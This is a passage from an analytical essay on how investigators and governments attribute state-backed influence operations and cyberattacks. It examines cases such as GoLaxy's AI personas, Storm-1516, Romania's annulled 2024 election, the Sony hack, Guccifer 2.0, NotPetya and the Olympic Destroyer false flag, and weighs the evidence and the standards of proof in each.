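Kiriyenko allegedly signs off on major operations, but a campaign with 21 accounts and Pages might go ahead without his knowledge. That would matter little for a sanctions listing, which concerns the agency as a whole, but it could matter a great deal under the "effective control" test, which depends on whether the state directed the particular conduct.

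### What the GoLaxy files show

Investigators needed evidence of who was behind Doppelgänger, an operation they already knew about, whereas with GoLaxy they had the company's documents and needed evidence of an operation.

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of PDFs in Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how he pasted passages into a language model to find out what the documents were about. He then showed them to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very sceptical. According to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the leaker was apparently an employee unhappy about wages and working conditions.

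In the files, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. The company claims the system can follow political debates, choose targets and quickly produce posts to counter opposing arguments. It collects material from Chinese and Western social networks, including about four million posts a day from X, and uses it to build profiles of individuals. Benson told The Record that the AI personas could adapt to the people they were talking to.

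GoLaxy profiled 117 current and former members of Congress, all Republicans, and tracked more than 2,000 other American public figures. The files do not show how detailed the profiles were or what GoLaxy intended to do with them. Lobbyists and embassies also keep notes on politicians, so the profiles alone are not evidence of an influence operation.

The evidence that GoLaxy ran operations is mixed. The New York Times reports that the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies. In Hong Kong, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and promoted messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, it recommended messages exploiting divisions among voters, but this does not prove that anyone posted them.

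The files also do not establish whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. This uncertainty would be a serious problem for anyone enforcing a ban on AI-enabled operations. The Covid campaign is one of the clearest examples of deception in the files, but its fake accounts could have been run entirely by hand. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of GoLaxy operations in the United States.

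Some accounts of the files combine facts from different years. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had built personas using tools that included DeepSeek's reasoning model, and had allegedly used them before the Taiwanese election. DeepSeek released that model a year after the election, so although GoLaxy may well have used personas in Taiwan before the vote, they did not run on this model. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and The New York Times found the reference to DeepSeek on GoLaxy's website.

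The evidence linking GoLaxy to the Chinese state is stronger than the evidence linking it to any particular set of posts. GoLaxy claims in the files to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed this. The state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company. Officials also told The New York Times that the Chinese government endorsed GoLaxy's information operations but might not direct its daily work. Defense One (2025) likewise reported no public confirmation of direct government control. Endorsement and ownership might satisfy a sanctions body, but they would not establish effective control.

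GoLaxy denied almost all of the allegations, telling The New York Times that it was an independent commercial business, had built no bot network and had done no work on Hong Kong or elections. After the newspaper contacted it, the company removed references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein said that a section on government relationships disappeared. The deletions make the claim of independence harder to believe, since GoLaxy had been advertising its government work. They do not prove that the files are authentic, because a falsely accused company might also delete pages that had become embarrassing.

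Outsiders could not examine the documents at first. Axios could not independently verify them in August 2025, and Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) said the university was releasing them in stages. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, have since put an archive online. Anyone who reads Chinese can now check the translations and look for contradictions, but they would need a platform's records to check whether GoLaxy's fake accounts existed.

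The same difficulty applies to newer operations. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) describes AI personas in Taiwan's local election campaign that began by posting about things like food, animals and celebrities. Groups aligned with the Chinese government apparently control them. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) credits the research to Vanderbilt University. These personas resemble the ones in GoLaxy's files, but any competent contractor would try to build an audience before turning to politics. An invoice or a list of accounts would be much better evidence of who runs the personas.

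### Storm-1516: from public traces to Russian intelligence

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, began its investigation of Storm-1516 with publicly visible evidence. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads invented scandals through deepfakes and videos with amateur actors. SGDSN, the French defence secretariat to which VIGINUM belongs, published the findings in May 2025 as *Rapport Storm 1516*. The report examines 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, 35 of which were aimed at Ukraine's reputation.

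VIGINUM's firmest finding about a person is that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who moved to Russia in 2016, registered and maintained the websites of a network known as CopyCop. VIGINUM started from sites he had openly claimed as his own, such as badvolf.com, registered in 2017. Many fake news sites shared IP addresses with his sites or had been registered and configured in similar ways. By March 2025 VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to CopyCop, which repeated almost all of Storm-1516's stories. It also concluded that Dougan might help to write the stories.

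One of the sites imitated the page of Ensemble, President Macron's coalition, before France's 2024 parliamentary elections. It offered voters a €100 "Macron bonus" for their vote and asked for their social security numbers. VIGINUM attributed the site to CopyCop's operators with high confidence, and Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future agreed. Part of the evidence was a shared internet address. Hosting companies often put many customers' sites on one address, so this would be weak evidence without the other similarities.

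VIGINUM then looked for links between Storm-1516 and Project Lakhta, another name for the Internet Research Agency (IRA). On 20 October 2023 someone registered a French site about Ukraine's Azov battalion. VIGINUM attributes the site to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days after the registration, Storm-1516 published a fake testimony by an Algerian who claimed to have joined the battalion, apparently to draw attention to the site. Lakhta's accounts then helped spread it.

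Much the same thing happened that December with a site about transgender rights in Ukraine, five days after its registration. Storm-1516's operators might have come across one site by chance and decided to use it, but two such coincidences would be hard to explain. VIGINUM argues that the operators could not have done this without coordinating. Its argument depends on Lakhta having created both sites, as VIGINUM believes.

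The evidence of payments came from the recipients. A South African news site admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish one of the stories, and an influencer on X admitted to being paid for about ten posts. These admissions show that somebody was buying publicity, but they do not identify the client because the money came through intermediaries.

VIGINUM had to rely on others to link Storm-1516 to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Documents that The Washington Post obtained from a European intelligence service alleged that Yury Khoroshenky, an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, had financed and coordinated Storm-1516. They also described regular meetings between Khoroshenky, Dougan and the head of a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the think tank and accused the GRU of supporting its operations.

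VIGINUM could not confirm that the think tank, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 was directly involved. But it found a conference programme from October 2022 that listed a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshyovsky as the think tank's deputy director. According to the intelligence documents, Khoroshenky sometimes used that surname. VIGINUM then found leaked personal data that listed the GRU's Moscow headquarters as the address of a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky. Journalists have used the same address to identify other GRU officers.

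This makes the allegation more credible, but VIGINUM could not be certain that the entry was a genuine slip by an intelligence officer. The new evidence is also not fully independent, because VIGINUM was searching for a name supplied by the intelligence documents. Even if the man is a GRU officer, that does not prove he paid for Storm-1516.

VIGINUM's wording reflects these differences. It expressed "high confidence" in particular links, such as the registration of the fake Ensemble site, but wrote that a Russian intelligence service had "potentially" coordinated the operation. It concluded that Storm-1516 met the criteria for foreign digital interference. Under French rules, this includes operations by foreign private groups, so the conclusion did not require proof of the GRU's role.

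The French government's statement was less careful than VIGINUM's report. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day, described Storm-1516 as created by Russia "as part of its information war". It then called the operation "reportedly linked" to people and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the Russian government. The second description is much nearer to what VIGINUM had established.

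Later accounts can make the evidence seem more independent than it is. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that multiple sources have attributed Storm-1516 to Russian state actors, citing Microsoft, the US Treasury and VIGINUM. But Microsoft described Storm-1516 as a likely offshoot of the IRA, and VIGINUM relied partly on the Treasury for its discussion of the think tank. Treating these as three separate confirmations of state control would count some of the evidence twice.

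Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's 2026 reporting that the group probably includes former employees of the IRA and has links to the GRU. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that, according to Bloomberg, Ukrainian intelligence alleged that Unit 29155 had financed the network's servers and the AI tools used to make its videos. Ukrainian intelligence has good reasons to investigate Storm-1516 closely, but it also has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, so bank records would help to settle whether the allegation is true.

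The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025 for running the fake websites, according to The Ukrainian Week. Russia gave him a medal the same month, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war". The award suggests that the Russian state was pleased with his work, but does not prove that the state ordered it.

### Romania's annulled election

Sanctions can wait until investigators have collected more evidence. Romania's Constitutional Court had only days.

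On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist candidate who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. The president declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry on 4 December. Two days later, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

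According to the notes, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in supporting Georgescu in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little before then. A TikTok user whom the notes identified as the businessman Bogdan Peschir had paid about $381,000 in a month to other users involved in promoting Georgescu. The notes also recorded more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems.

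The intelligence services thought the scale of the cyberattacks suggested a state with considerable resources, and they described Russia's wider hostility towards Romania. But the published notes contained no order, payment or message that connected a Russian official to the TikTok campaign. The public evidence of coordination between accounts was fairly detailed, but the case against Russia relied mostly on motive, scale and resemblance to earlier campaigns.

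The court found that the campaign had distorted voters' choices and denied the candidates equal opportunities. Its reasons included undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI to promote one candidate. It did not need to establish that Russia was responsible, because a purely Romanian campaign could have broken the same rules. But the court acted on its own initiative and held no hearing at which Georgescu could challenge the notes.

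Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding of one TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was in the governing coalition. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but denied intending to help Georgescu. The campaign did resemble a Russian operation in Ukraine, as one of the declassified notes had said, but its client was Romanian. Snoop's report did not rule out Russian involvement, because this campaign was only part of the activity and someone else could have redirected it to help Georgescu.

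In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors sent Georgescu and the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra to trial over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment. They also presented evidence of what they described as a Russian hybrid campaign during the election. But the main charges concerned the alleged plan, so even a conviction might not establish who was behind the TikTok accounts.

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published an urgent report on the general question of annulling elections. It advised that courts should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances and should state exactly which violations they found and on what evidence. It said classified intelligence should provide context but not be the only basis for a decision, because the public and the candidates cannot check it. It also noted that it is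 hard to prove that an online campaign changed a result.

The court's defenders can point out that the second round was two days away. If it had gone ahead, Romania might have had a president whose victory depended on an illegal campaign, and removing him later would have been much harder. But the court cancelled votes that millions of people had already cast, on the basis of notes that had been public for two days. Election officials barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, which Nicușor Dan won.

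### Delay, openness and consequences

The four cases differ in how long attribution took and in how much of the evidence outsiders could examine.

| Case | Time taken | Main evidence for state involvement | What outsiders can check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger | Contractor named within months; Kremlin official about two years later | Internal plans, meeting notes and hacked messages | Cloned sites and the documents released in the US | Sanctions and domain seizures; campaign continued |
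| GoLaxy | About 20 months from the Taiwan recommendations to publication | Company files and former US officials | The archive, but few actual posts or accounts | Publicity; company edited its website |
| Storm-1516 | 16 months from the first known operation to the US Treasury's allegations | Intelligence documents and the Treasury's findings | Websites and archived posts, but not the alleged GRU payments | Sanctions on the think tank and Dougan |
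| Romania | 10 days from the first round to the declassified notes | Intelligence assessments | Some TikTok activity, but not the alleged Russian role | Election annulled two days later |

Doppelgänger was the only case in which the public got documents connecting a known operation to named officials. Romania took the most drastic step and had the least time to test its evidence. It could take that step partly because its election law did not require attribution to a state, whereas an international ban on state-run operations would.

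A leak can also help complete attributions that platforms and AI companies have left unfinished. The Insider reports that the SDA created supposedly independent expert organisations in Israel. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI and Meta traced only as far as Russia, also presented itself as an Israeli group of experts. This resemblance does not prove a connection, but anyone with the SDA's files could search them for the institute's name.

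### Forged, selective and secret evidence

Leaked files about propaganda firms need careful checking because these firms routinely forge documents. The Insider reported that SDA employees invented orders from Ukraine's defence ministry and called their fake photographs, videos and documents "augmented reality". An intelligence service that wanted to frame the SDA could use the same skills to forge a leak.

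A leak can mix altered documents with genuine ones, so authenticating most of it does not authenticate the rest. In *Tainted Leaks* (2017), the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined emails stolen from the journalist David Satter. A pro-Russian group published them after someone had altered a document to make it look as if he was paying for articles critical of the Russian government. Much of the material was genuine, which made the altered document easier to believe.

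The best way to authenticate a leaked document is to check it for details that a forger could not have known. Suppose a leaked contract for the Harbour posts comes with the recovery phone numbers of all 200 accounts, which the platform has never published. If the numbers match the platform's records, the document almost certainly came from the operators or from someone with access to the platform's data. A list of account names would be much less convincing, because anyone could have copied it from the public posts. Dates stored in a file are also poor evidence, since they are easy to change.

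Genuine files can also mislead. GoLaxy's leaker may have taken only the most damaging documents, and GoLaxy had reason to exaggerate its abilities to clients. The European intelligence service that gave documents to The Washington Post presumably chose which ones to hand over. Readers cannot know whether it left out any that pointed to another organisation.

Files from one contractor can also lead investigators to credit it with too much. The Insider reports that SDA employees spread a false story about Ukraine's President Zelensky buying two luxury yachts. VIGINUM attributes that story to Storm-1516. Both could be right, because VIGINUM also found Doppelgänger repeating Storm-1516's stories. But an investigator who had only the SDA's files might conclude that the SDA had invented the story.

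Propagandists also invent attributions. In March 2024, Storm-1516 spread a story that the US State Department was secretly running Doppelgänger with help from exiled members of the Russian opposition. A forged State Department memo would have been an obvious next step. Publishing real documents makes such a forgery easier to expose, but it also gives forgers examples to copy.

Governments could make their findings easier to check by releasing more intelligence, but they often have good reasons not to. Publishing an intercepted call reveals to the target which phone is being monitored. If only a few people saw a document, publishing it could endanger an informant among them. Le Rubicon's *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (2025) notes that states base public attributions at least partly on intelligence, some of which comes from other countries. A government may need its partner's permission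 to publish that material. The article nevertheless argues that more transparent and precise disclosures have strategic value, especially against Russia.

Secrecy can also conceal weak evidence. When the US Treasury accused the GRU of supporting the Moscow think tank, it suggested that Unit 29155 was involved but did not name Khoroshenky. The Treasury may have been protecting a source or may have doubted that he was the right man.

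## What attributing cyberattacks has taught

Governments that blamed others for cyberattacks had to choose between protecting their sources and proving their accusations long before operators had generative AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Was North Korea behind the Sony hack* reports that in 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, thought culprits were so hard to identify that checking compliance with a cyber arms control agreement would be "almost impossible". Governments now regularly and publicly blame each other for cyberattacks. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* describes attribution as still tedious, but finds that states have become better at it and that investigators have traced much of the significant activity.

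### How investigators got better

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree. Many people had thought that an investigation either found the culprit or ended at a disguised internet address. The paper divided the work into three layers. At the technical layer, analysts use malicious code, server addresses and log files to work out how the intruders got in. At the operational layer, they combine this with other information and test competing explanations of what the operation was. At the strategic layer, officials decide who was responsible and why.

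Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because code rarely reveals a motive. Investigators therefore need a wider range of sources as they move up. In 1998 Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at American government agencies, contractors and universities, overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, informants and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which analysts checked for new communications equipment. Together these sources allowed investigators to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

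A private researcher can sometimes trace intrusions to an organisation without such sources. Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several related intrusions. Registration data connected it to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Hartley used the military hats and buildings in the pictures to identify the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Hackers don't wear uniforms that show who they work for, so investigators may have to identify one person before they can identify an organisation.

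### Sony: sanctions first, public evidence later

In November 2014 hackers stole confidential data from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Within weeks the FBI blamed the North Korean government, giving three reasons in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*: the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware, it contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and media in 2013. The FBI withheld other evidence to protect its sources.

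Many security experts were unconvinced. The researcher Marc Rogers objected that related malware can have different operators, as International Business Times reported. He also thought that passwords written into the malware pointed to an insider. In *The Government Must Show Us the Evidence That North Korea Attacked Sony* (2015), Schneier noted that the hackers had not mentioned the film until the press did. He accepted that the government might have convincing secret evidence, but pointed out that people could have said the same about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. CrowdStrike's Dmitri Alperovitch replied in Business Insider's *Stop Saying North Korea Didn't Hack Sony* that infrastructure and malware linked the attack to North Korean activity dating back to 2006, and that the sceptics had produced no evidence that North Korea was not responsible.

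A fuller case became public only in September 2018, long after President Obama had imposed sanctions. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, drew on about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on 85 formal requests to foreign countries. The suspect was Park Jin Hyok, a programmer at Chosun Expo, which the FBI called a front company for the North Korean government.

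Park had used his real name on accounts for ordinary programming work. One of these had several links to an account in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", who was probably invented. Registration details or a shared computer connected the Kim account to at least three accounts that hackers had used against several victims, including Sony and Bangladesh's central bank.

This largely answered Rogers, because it connected the attacks through people's accounts and devices as well as similar code. But Shields only had to show probable cause for an arrest, and no court has tried Park. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* noted that he was presumed innocent, but also announced that the Treasury had sanctioned him the same day.

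The sceptics of 2014 were therefore probably wrong about North Korea but right that the published evidence was thin. Anyone who must judge a new accusation within weeks is likely to have similarly thin evidence.

### The officers behind Guccifer 2.0

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of 12 Russian military intelligence (GRU) officers covers both hacking and an influence operation. Prosecutors alleged that in 2016 the officers stole emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Democratic Party, then published them through two false identities: "DCLeaks," supposedly a group of American activists, and "Guccifer 2.0," supposedly a lone Romanian hacker.

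Guccifer 2.0 appeared the day after the Democratic National Committee publicly blamed Russia. The prosecutors alleged that on 15 June 2016, between 4.19 and 4.56 p.m. Moscow time, someone logged into a server managed by the GRU's Unit 74455 and searched for English phrases, including "think twice about" and "company's competence". At 7.02 p.m. Guccifer 2.0 published its first blog post, which contained many of the same phrases. If the search records are genuine and the unit managed the server, a coincidence is very hard to believe.

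Payments connected the two identities. In March 2016 the officers allegedly used bitcoin from one address to buy access to a VPN, which they later used to log into Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account. In April they used the rest to rent a Malaysian server, which hosted the DCLeaks website. This shared source of funds would be unlikely if DCLeaks were run by American activists and Guccifer 2.0 were a lone Romanian, as they claimed.

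The same computer that ran the DCLeaks Twitter account also ran an account urging Americans to join a "flash mob" against Clinton. No one could have learned this from the posts alone. Investigators could trace this part of the influence operation partly because its operators shared equipment with hackers who were the subject of a large criminal investigation.

The indictment gave the defendants' ranks, their units and the addresses of their buildings. Since the GRU is part of the Russian state, the prosecutors did not have to prove that a government controlled a contractor. But they did not explain how they had learned about the searches or how they knew who managed the server. A grand jury approved the charges without hearing a defence.

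Some outside researchers could compare the charges with their own records. John Hultquist of the security company FireEye said in SC Magazine's *Mueller indicts 12 Russian military intel officers for DNC hacks* that Unit 26165 looked a lot like APT28, a group his company already tracked and had originally suspected. He connected the other unit's activity to incidents involving election systems. FireEye's earlier suspicion made the accusation more credible, although the company could not confirm the officers' names from its files.

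### NotPetya: many governments, little published evidence

NotPetya was destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017. It looked like the work of criminals demanding a ransom. In February 2018 several governments blamed Russia in coordinated statements.

The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reported the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". Ministers used that assessment and "the broader context" to conclude that the Kremlin was responsible. This separated the analysts' finding from the political judgement, but the statement included no technical evidence for either. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Russia categorically denied the accusation.

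The allies' claims differed. The White House also blamed the Russian military and promised "international consequences", according to RFE/RL. Canada's signals intelligence agency, as quoted by IT World Canada, said only that actors in Russia had developed the malware, which is a finding about place on the attribution ladder. News reports that counted Canada among the governments blaming the Russian military would have overstated the agreement.

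As with Storm-1516, the accusing governments may have shared evidence, so their findings may not have been independent. Their agreement still has some value, because each government risks its reputation and can ask to see the others' evidence.

The United States charged six officers of Unit 74455 in October 2020 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020). Geller (2020) reported that the charges covered NotPetya and an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics. Prosecutors named individuals more than two and a half years after the governments had named the Russian military.

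### Planted and borrowed traces

The Olympics attack was a false flag. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer wiped computers used for the Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the malware's file-wiping component resembled programs made by the Lazarus Group, the hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to the Sony attack.

The best clue was a hidden record called a Rich header, which Microsoft's software adds to most Windows programs and which lists the tools used to build them. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in a Lazarus program. Kaspersky later wrote that this match and other similarities had led researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive and what they found at an affected site in South Korea did not fit that conclusion, so they looked again.

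The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolset came out, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

Another version of the malware supported this conclusion. The attackers had apparently built it at 10.42 GMT on the day of the attack, less than two hours after they attacked hotels in Pyeongchang. It had a genuine header and no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down. Kaspersky suggested that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to fake the header.

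Exposing the forgery removed the strongest evidence against Lazarus but did not identify the real attackers. A Kaspersky researcher told SBS that he was certain about the false flag but did not know who was behind the hack. The United States charged the GRU officers two years later.

Turla, a Russian hacking group, created a harder problem by using real Iranian tools. In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reported that Turla had broken into an Iranian hacking group's infrastructure and used that group's malware and access to spy on other victims. The Iranians almost certainly did not know. An investigator working for one of those victims could have correctly identified the malware as Iranian but wrongly blamed Iran for the spying.

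The agencies had to look at how the hackers controlled the malware. Checking it for inconsistencies would not have helped, because nobody had forged it. In some cases someone had installed a program from an address associated with the Iranian group, and Turla's own servers had later connected to that program. An investigator who saw only the installation would have had no reason to suspect Russia.

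Influence operators can copy both methods. A Harbour operator could ask a chatbot to add mistakes typical of Persian speakers, or buy accounts that an Iranian network had already used. In the first case, investigators might notice that the mistakes didn't match the operator's working notes. In the second, they would need to know when the accounts were sold. The platform might have that information, but an outsider reading the posts would not.

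### When rivals accuse each other

China has increasingly answered American accusations with its own. In 2022 its national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, describing them as NSA employees who had attacked systems for the Asian Winter Games.

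Some of China's evidence closely resembled America's. The investigators of the university case said that the hackers kept American office hours, rested on American public holidays and used English-language settings. American prosecutors had used similar reasoning in 2014, when they charged five Chinese officers whose equipment was inactive at night, at weekends and at lunchtime in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake, and their warning applies equally to both accusations.

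The Chinese investigators also identified NSA tools and compared some of them with tools that hackers had leaked in 2016 and 2017. Other groups could have used the leaked tools, so it matters whether the intrusions came before the leaks. The accusation may well be true, since the NSA's job is to collect foreign intelligence. But outsiders could not examine the university's computers, just as they could not examine the evidence that the FBI withheld in the Sony case.

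The United States and China have even disputed whether a hacking group is real. The United States and its allies accused China of running Volt Typhoon, a group that had hidden inside American infrastructure. In 2024 China's computer virus centre published reports calling Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. The two governments accept no common arbiter, so other countries mostly have to decide whom to trust. A joint Chinese and American study published by the Carnegie Endowment describes the disagreement over public attribution as a growing strain on the two countries' relations.

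An international ban on influence operations would face the same problem. If the United States blamed China for a network of fake accounts, China could publish a file of similar length blaming the United States. Many readers would find China's accusation plausible, even if it were false, because the United States has already run a campaign against China's Covid vaccine.

### Standards without a judge

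In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations that accusations that a state has carried out wrongful cyber activity "should be substantiated". They also noted that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. All UN members accepted the experts' framework in 2021, which made it politically binding, according to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*. But it is not a treaty, and the experts did not define how much evidence is enough or who should see it.

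Eichensehr (2020) reported that the United States, France, the Netherlands and Britain were blocking the development of evidentiary standards. She proposed legally requiring governments to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation. Britain's NotPetya statement alone would not meet that requirement. The 2018 indictment would do better, because researchers could compare the domain names and units it listed with their own records. They still could not check the alleged searches on the Moscow server.

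Others wanted a new institution to do the checking. In 2017 Microsoft proposed an independent organisation of experts from governments and the private sector, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence. The same year *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, examined how an independent body could make findings more credible and proposed a consortium that would exclude governments. According to the Internet Governance Project, the consortium was meant to include members from rival parts of the world to reduce the risk of political influence.

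Neither body came into existence. The main difficulty is that a body without governments would lack the best evidence, while one that included them would depend on states that are often the suspects. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can gather a wide enough range of intelligence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. The states with that intelligence have little reason to share it, especially if sharing it meant losing control over when to accuse someone. Security companies hold useful records too, but they compete with each other, and their customers may prefer to keep a break-in quiet.

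The Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* describes continuing calls for more cooperation and agreed standards of evidence. A body that attributed influence operations would need data from social platforms and AI companies more than copies of malware. Those companies could perhaps supply it without exposing a spy, but they would have to protect their users' privacy, and a body with no legal powers could not make them take part.

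### What carries over to influence operations

Hackers leave evidence on their victims' computers, and victims usually want to help investigators. Malware also takes time to write, so hackers reuse it. Researchers connected Duqu, a spying program, to Stuxnet, which had damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, because the two programs shared code that was not widely available.

A post written with a public chatbot has no comparable history to trace, because thousands of strangers use the same model and an operator can start again with a new prompt in seconds. The operator can also rent accounts from one supplier and hire freelancers through another, and none of them needs to know who the client is. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how states already use non-state agents to hide their role in hacking, but influence work requires less specialised skill, so many more people can do it.

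The target of a hack often gives a clue to its purpose, too. Stolen missile designs suggest a different culprit from stolen credit card numbers. But posts against the Harbour base could serve a rival state, a fishing company, local pacifists or someone trying to discredit all of them, and each would target the same voters.

On the other hand, an influence operator has to reach people, while a spy can sit silently in a network for years. Guccifer 2.0 exchanged messages with journalists, a congressional candidate and a lobbyist, all of whom then had copies. Fake journalists must write to editors, and someone has to pay for adverts, websites and freelancers. Operators can repeat these contacts for months, which gives them many chances to make a mistake. *Rapport Storm 1516* included admissions from people who had accepted money to publish stories, a kind of witness that a hacked company doesn't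 have.

Investigators can use such traces only if they are allowed to collect them. Hacking is a crime in most countries, which helped the FBI get warrants and foreign assistance in the Sony case. Running 200 fake accounts is often legal, and many countries will not hand over private records for something their own law permits. A criminal ban such as the British one could therefore improve attribution as well as punish offenders.

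Investigators also need time and money. Rid and Buchanan found that the amount of damage often determines how much effort goes into an investigation. Governments could justify years of work on NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Few would send 85 requests abroad over the Harbour accounts, particularly if nobody could show that the accounts had changed any votes.

### Whether exposure changed behaviour

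Publishing the details of an operation often disrupts it, at least for a while. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report exposing APT1, a Chinese military hacking group. The group's reported activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the report, according to Rid and Buchanan. The operators of Careto, a spying campaign, shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it.

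Exposure may be enough to cause these retreats, even when no culprit is named. The hackers behind two other campaigns withdrew after Kaspersky published reports that identified no suspect or country. They had lost their secrecy, and defenders could now block their servers. A third group moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

The GRU's record is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that naming a state will deter it. Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, but the UK government's later *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* lists phishing emails that GRU hackers sent that May. American prosecutors charged a GRU officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, that July, and charged him again in 2020 with five others (The Hacker News, *U.S. Charges 6 Russian Intelligence Officers Over Destructive Cyberattacks*, 2020). The attacks in the second indictment continued until October 2019,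 according to Fry and Rebo's *Summary* (2020), though Kovalev may not have taken part in the last of them.

Russia might have done more if nobody had named its officers, but no one can observe what would have happened. Charges can also have effects that don't show up in attack counts, such as keeping officers from travelling to countries that might arrest them. But Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that states could lose their fear of being caught if accusations had no meaningful consequences.

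Newer accusations involve some of the same organisations. In April 2025 France blamed APT28 for attacks on French targets since 2021 and for hacking Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign. In July Britain sanctioned Unit 29155 and the two units in the 2018 indictment, Units 26165 and 74455. In December Germany blamed APT28 for an attack on its air traffic control authority in August 2024, and accused Russia of using Storm-1516 to interfere in Germany's 2025 election.

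The EU's sanctions on the Social Design Agency did not stop its campaigns. It is too early to tell whether the EU's November 2026 sanctions on the agency's staff will have more effect.

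## Combining the evidence, and how attributions have gone wrong

Investigators of the Harbour network might have phone numbers shared by accounts on the platform, a matching prompt from an AI company, and a rival state with an obvious motive. None of these would prove by itself that the state's defence ministry ordered the posts. The investigators would have to decide how much each piece adds, and whether any of it repeats evidence they have already counted.

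### The attribution framework

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence by what it describes and who can obtain it, to make this judgement more systematic. Technical evidence consists of the digital traces that operators leave, such as internet addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence covers how they work, such as when they post and how they disguise themselves. Contextual evidence covers the content of the posts, the political situation and who stands to benefit. All three can come from public sources, a company's proprietary records or classified intelligence.

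The table applies these categories to the Harbour case.

| | Open | Proprietary | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Registration records of a website that the accounts promote | Recovery phone numbers and payment cards | Intercepted traffic from the marketing firm |
| Behavioural | Times of public posts | Activity in private groups | An informant's account of how the firm trains its staff |
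| Contextual | Arguments against the base, and who gains from them | Resemblance to networks the platform removed earlier | A secret assessment of the rival state's aims |

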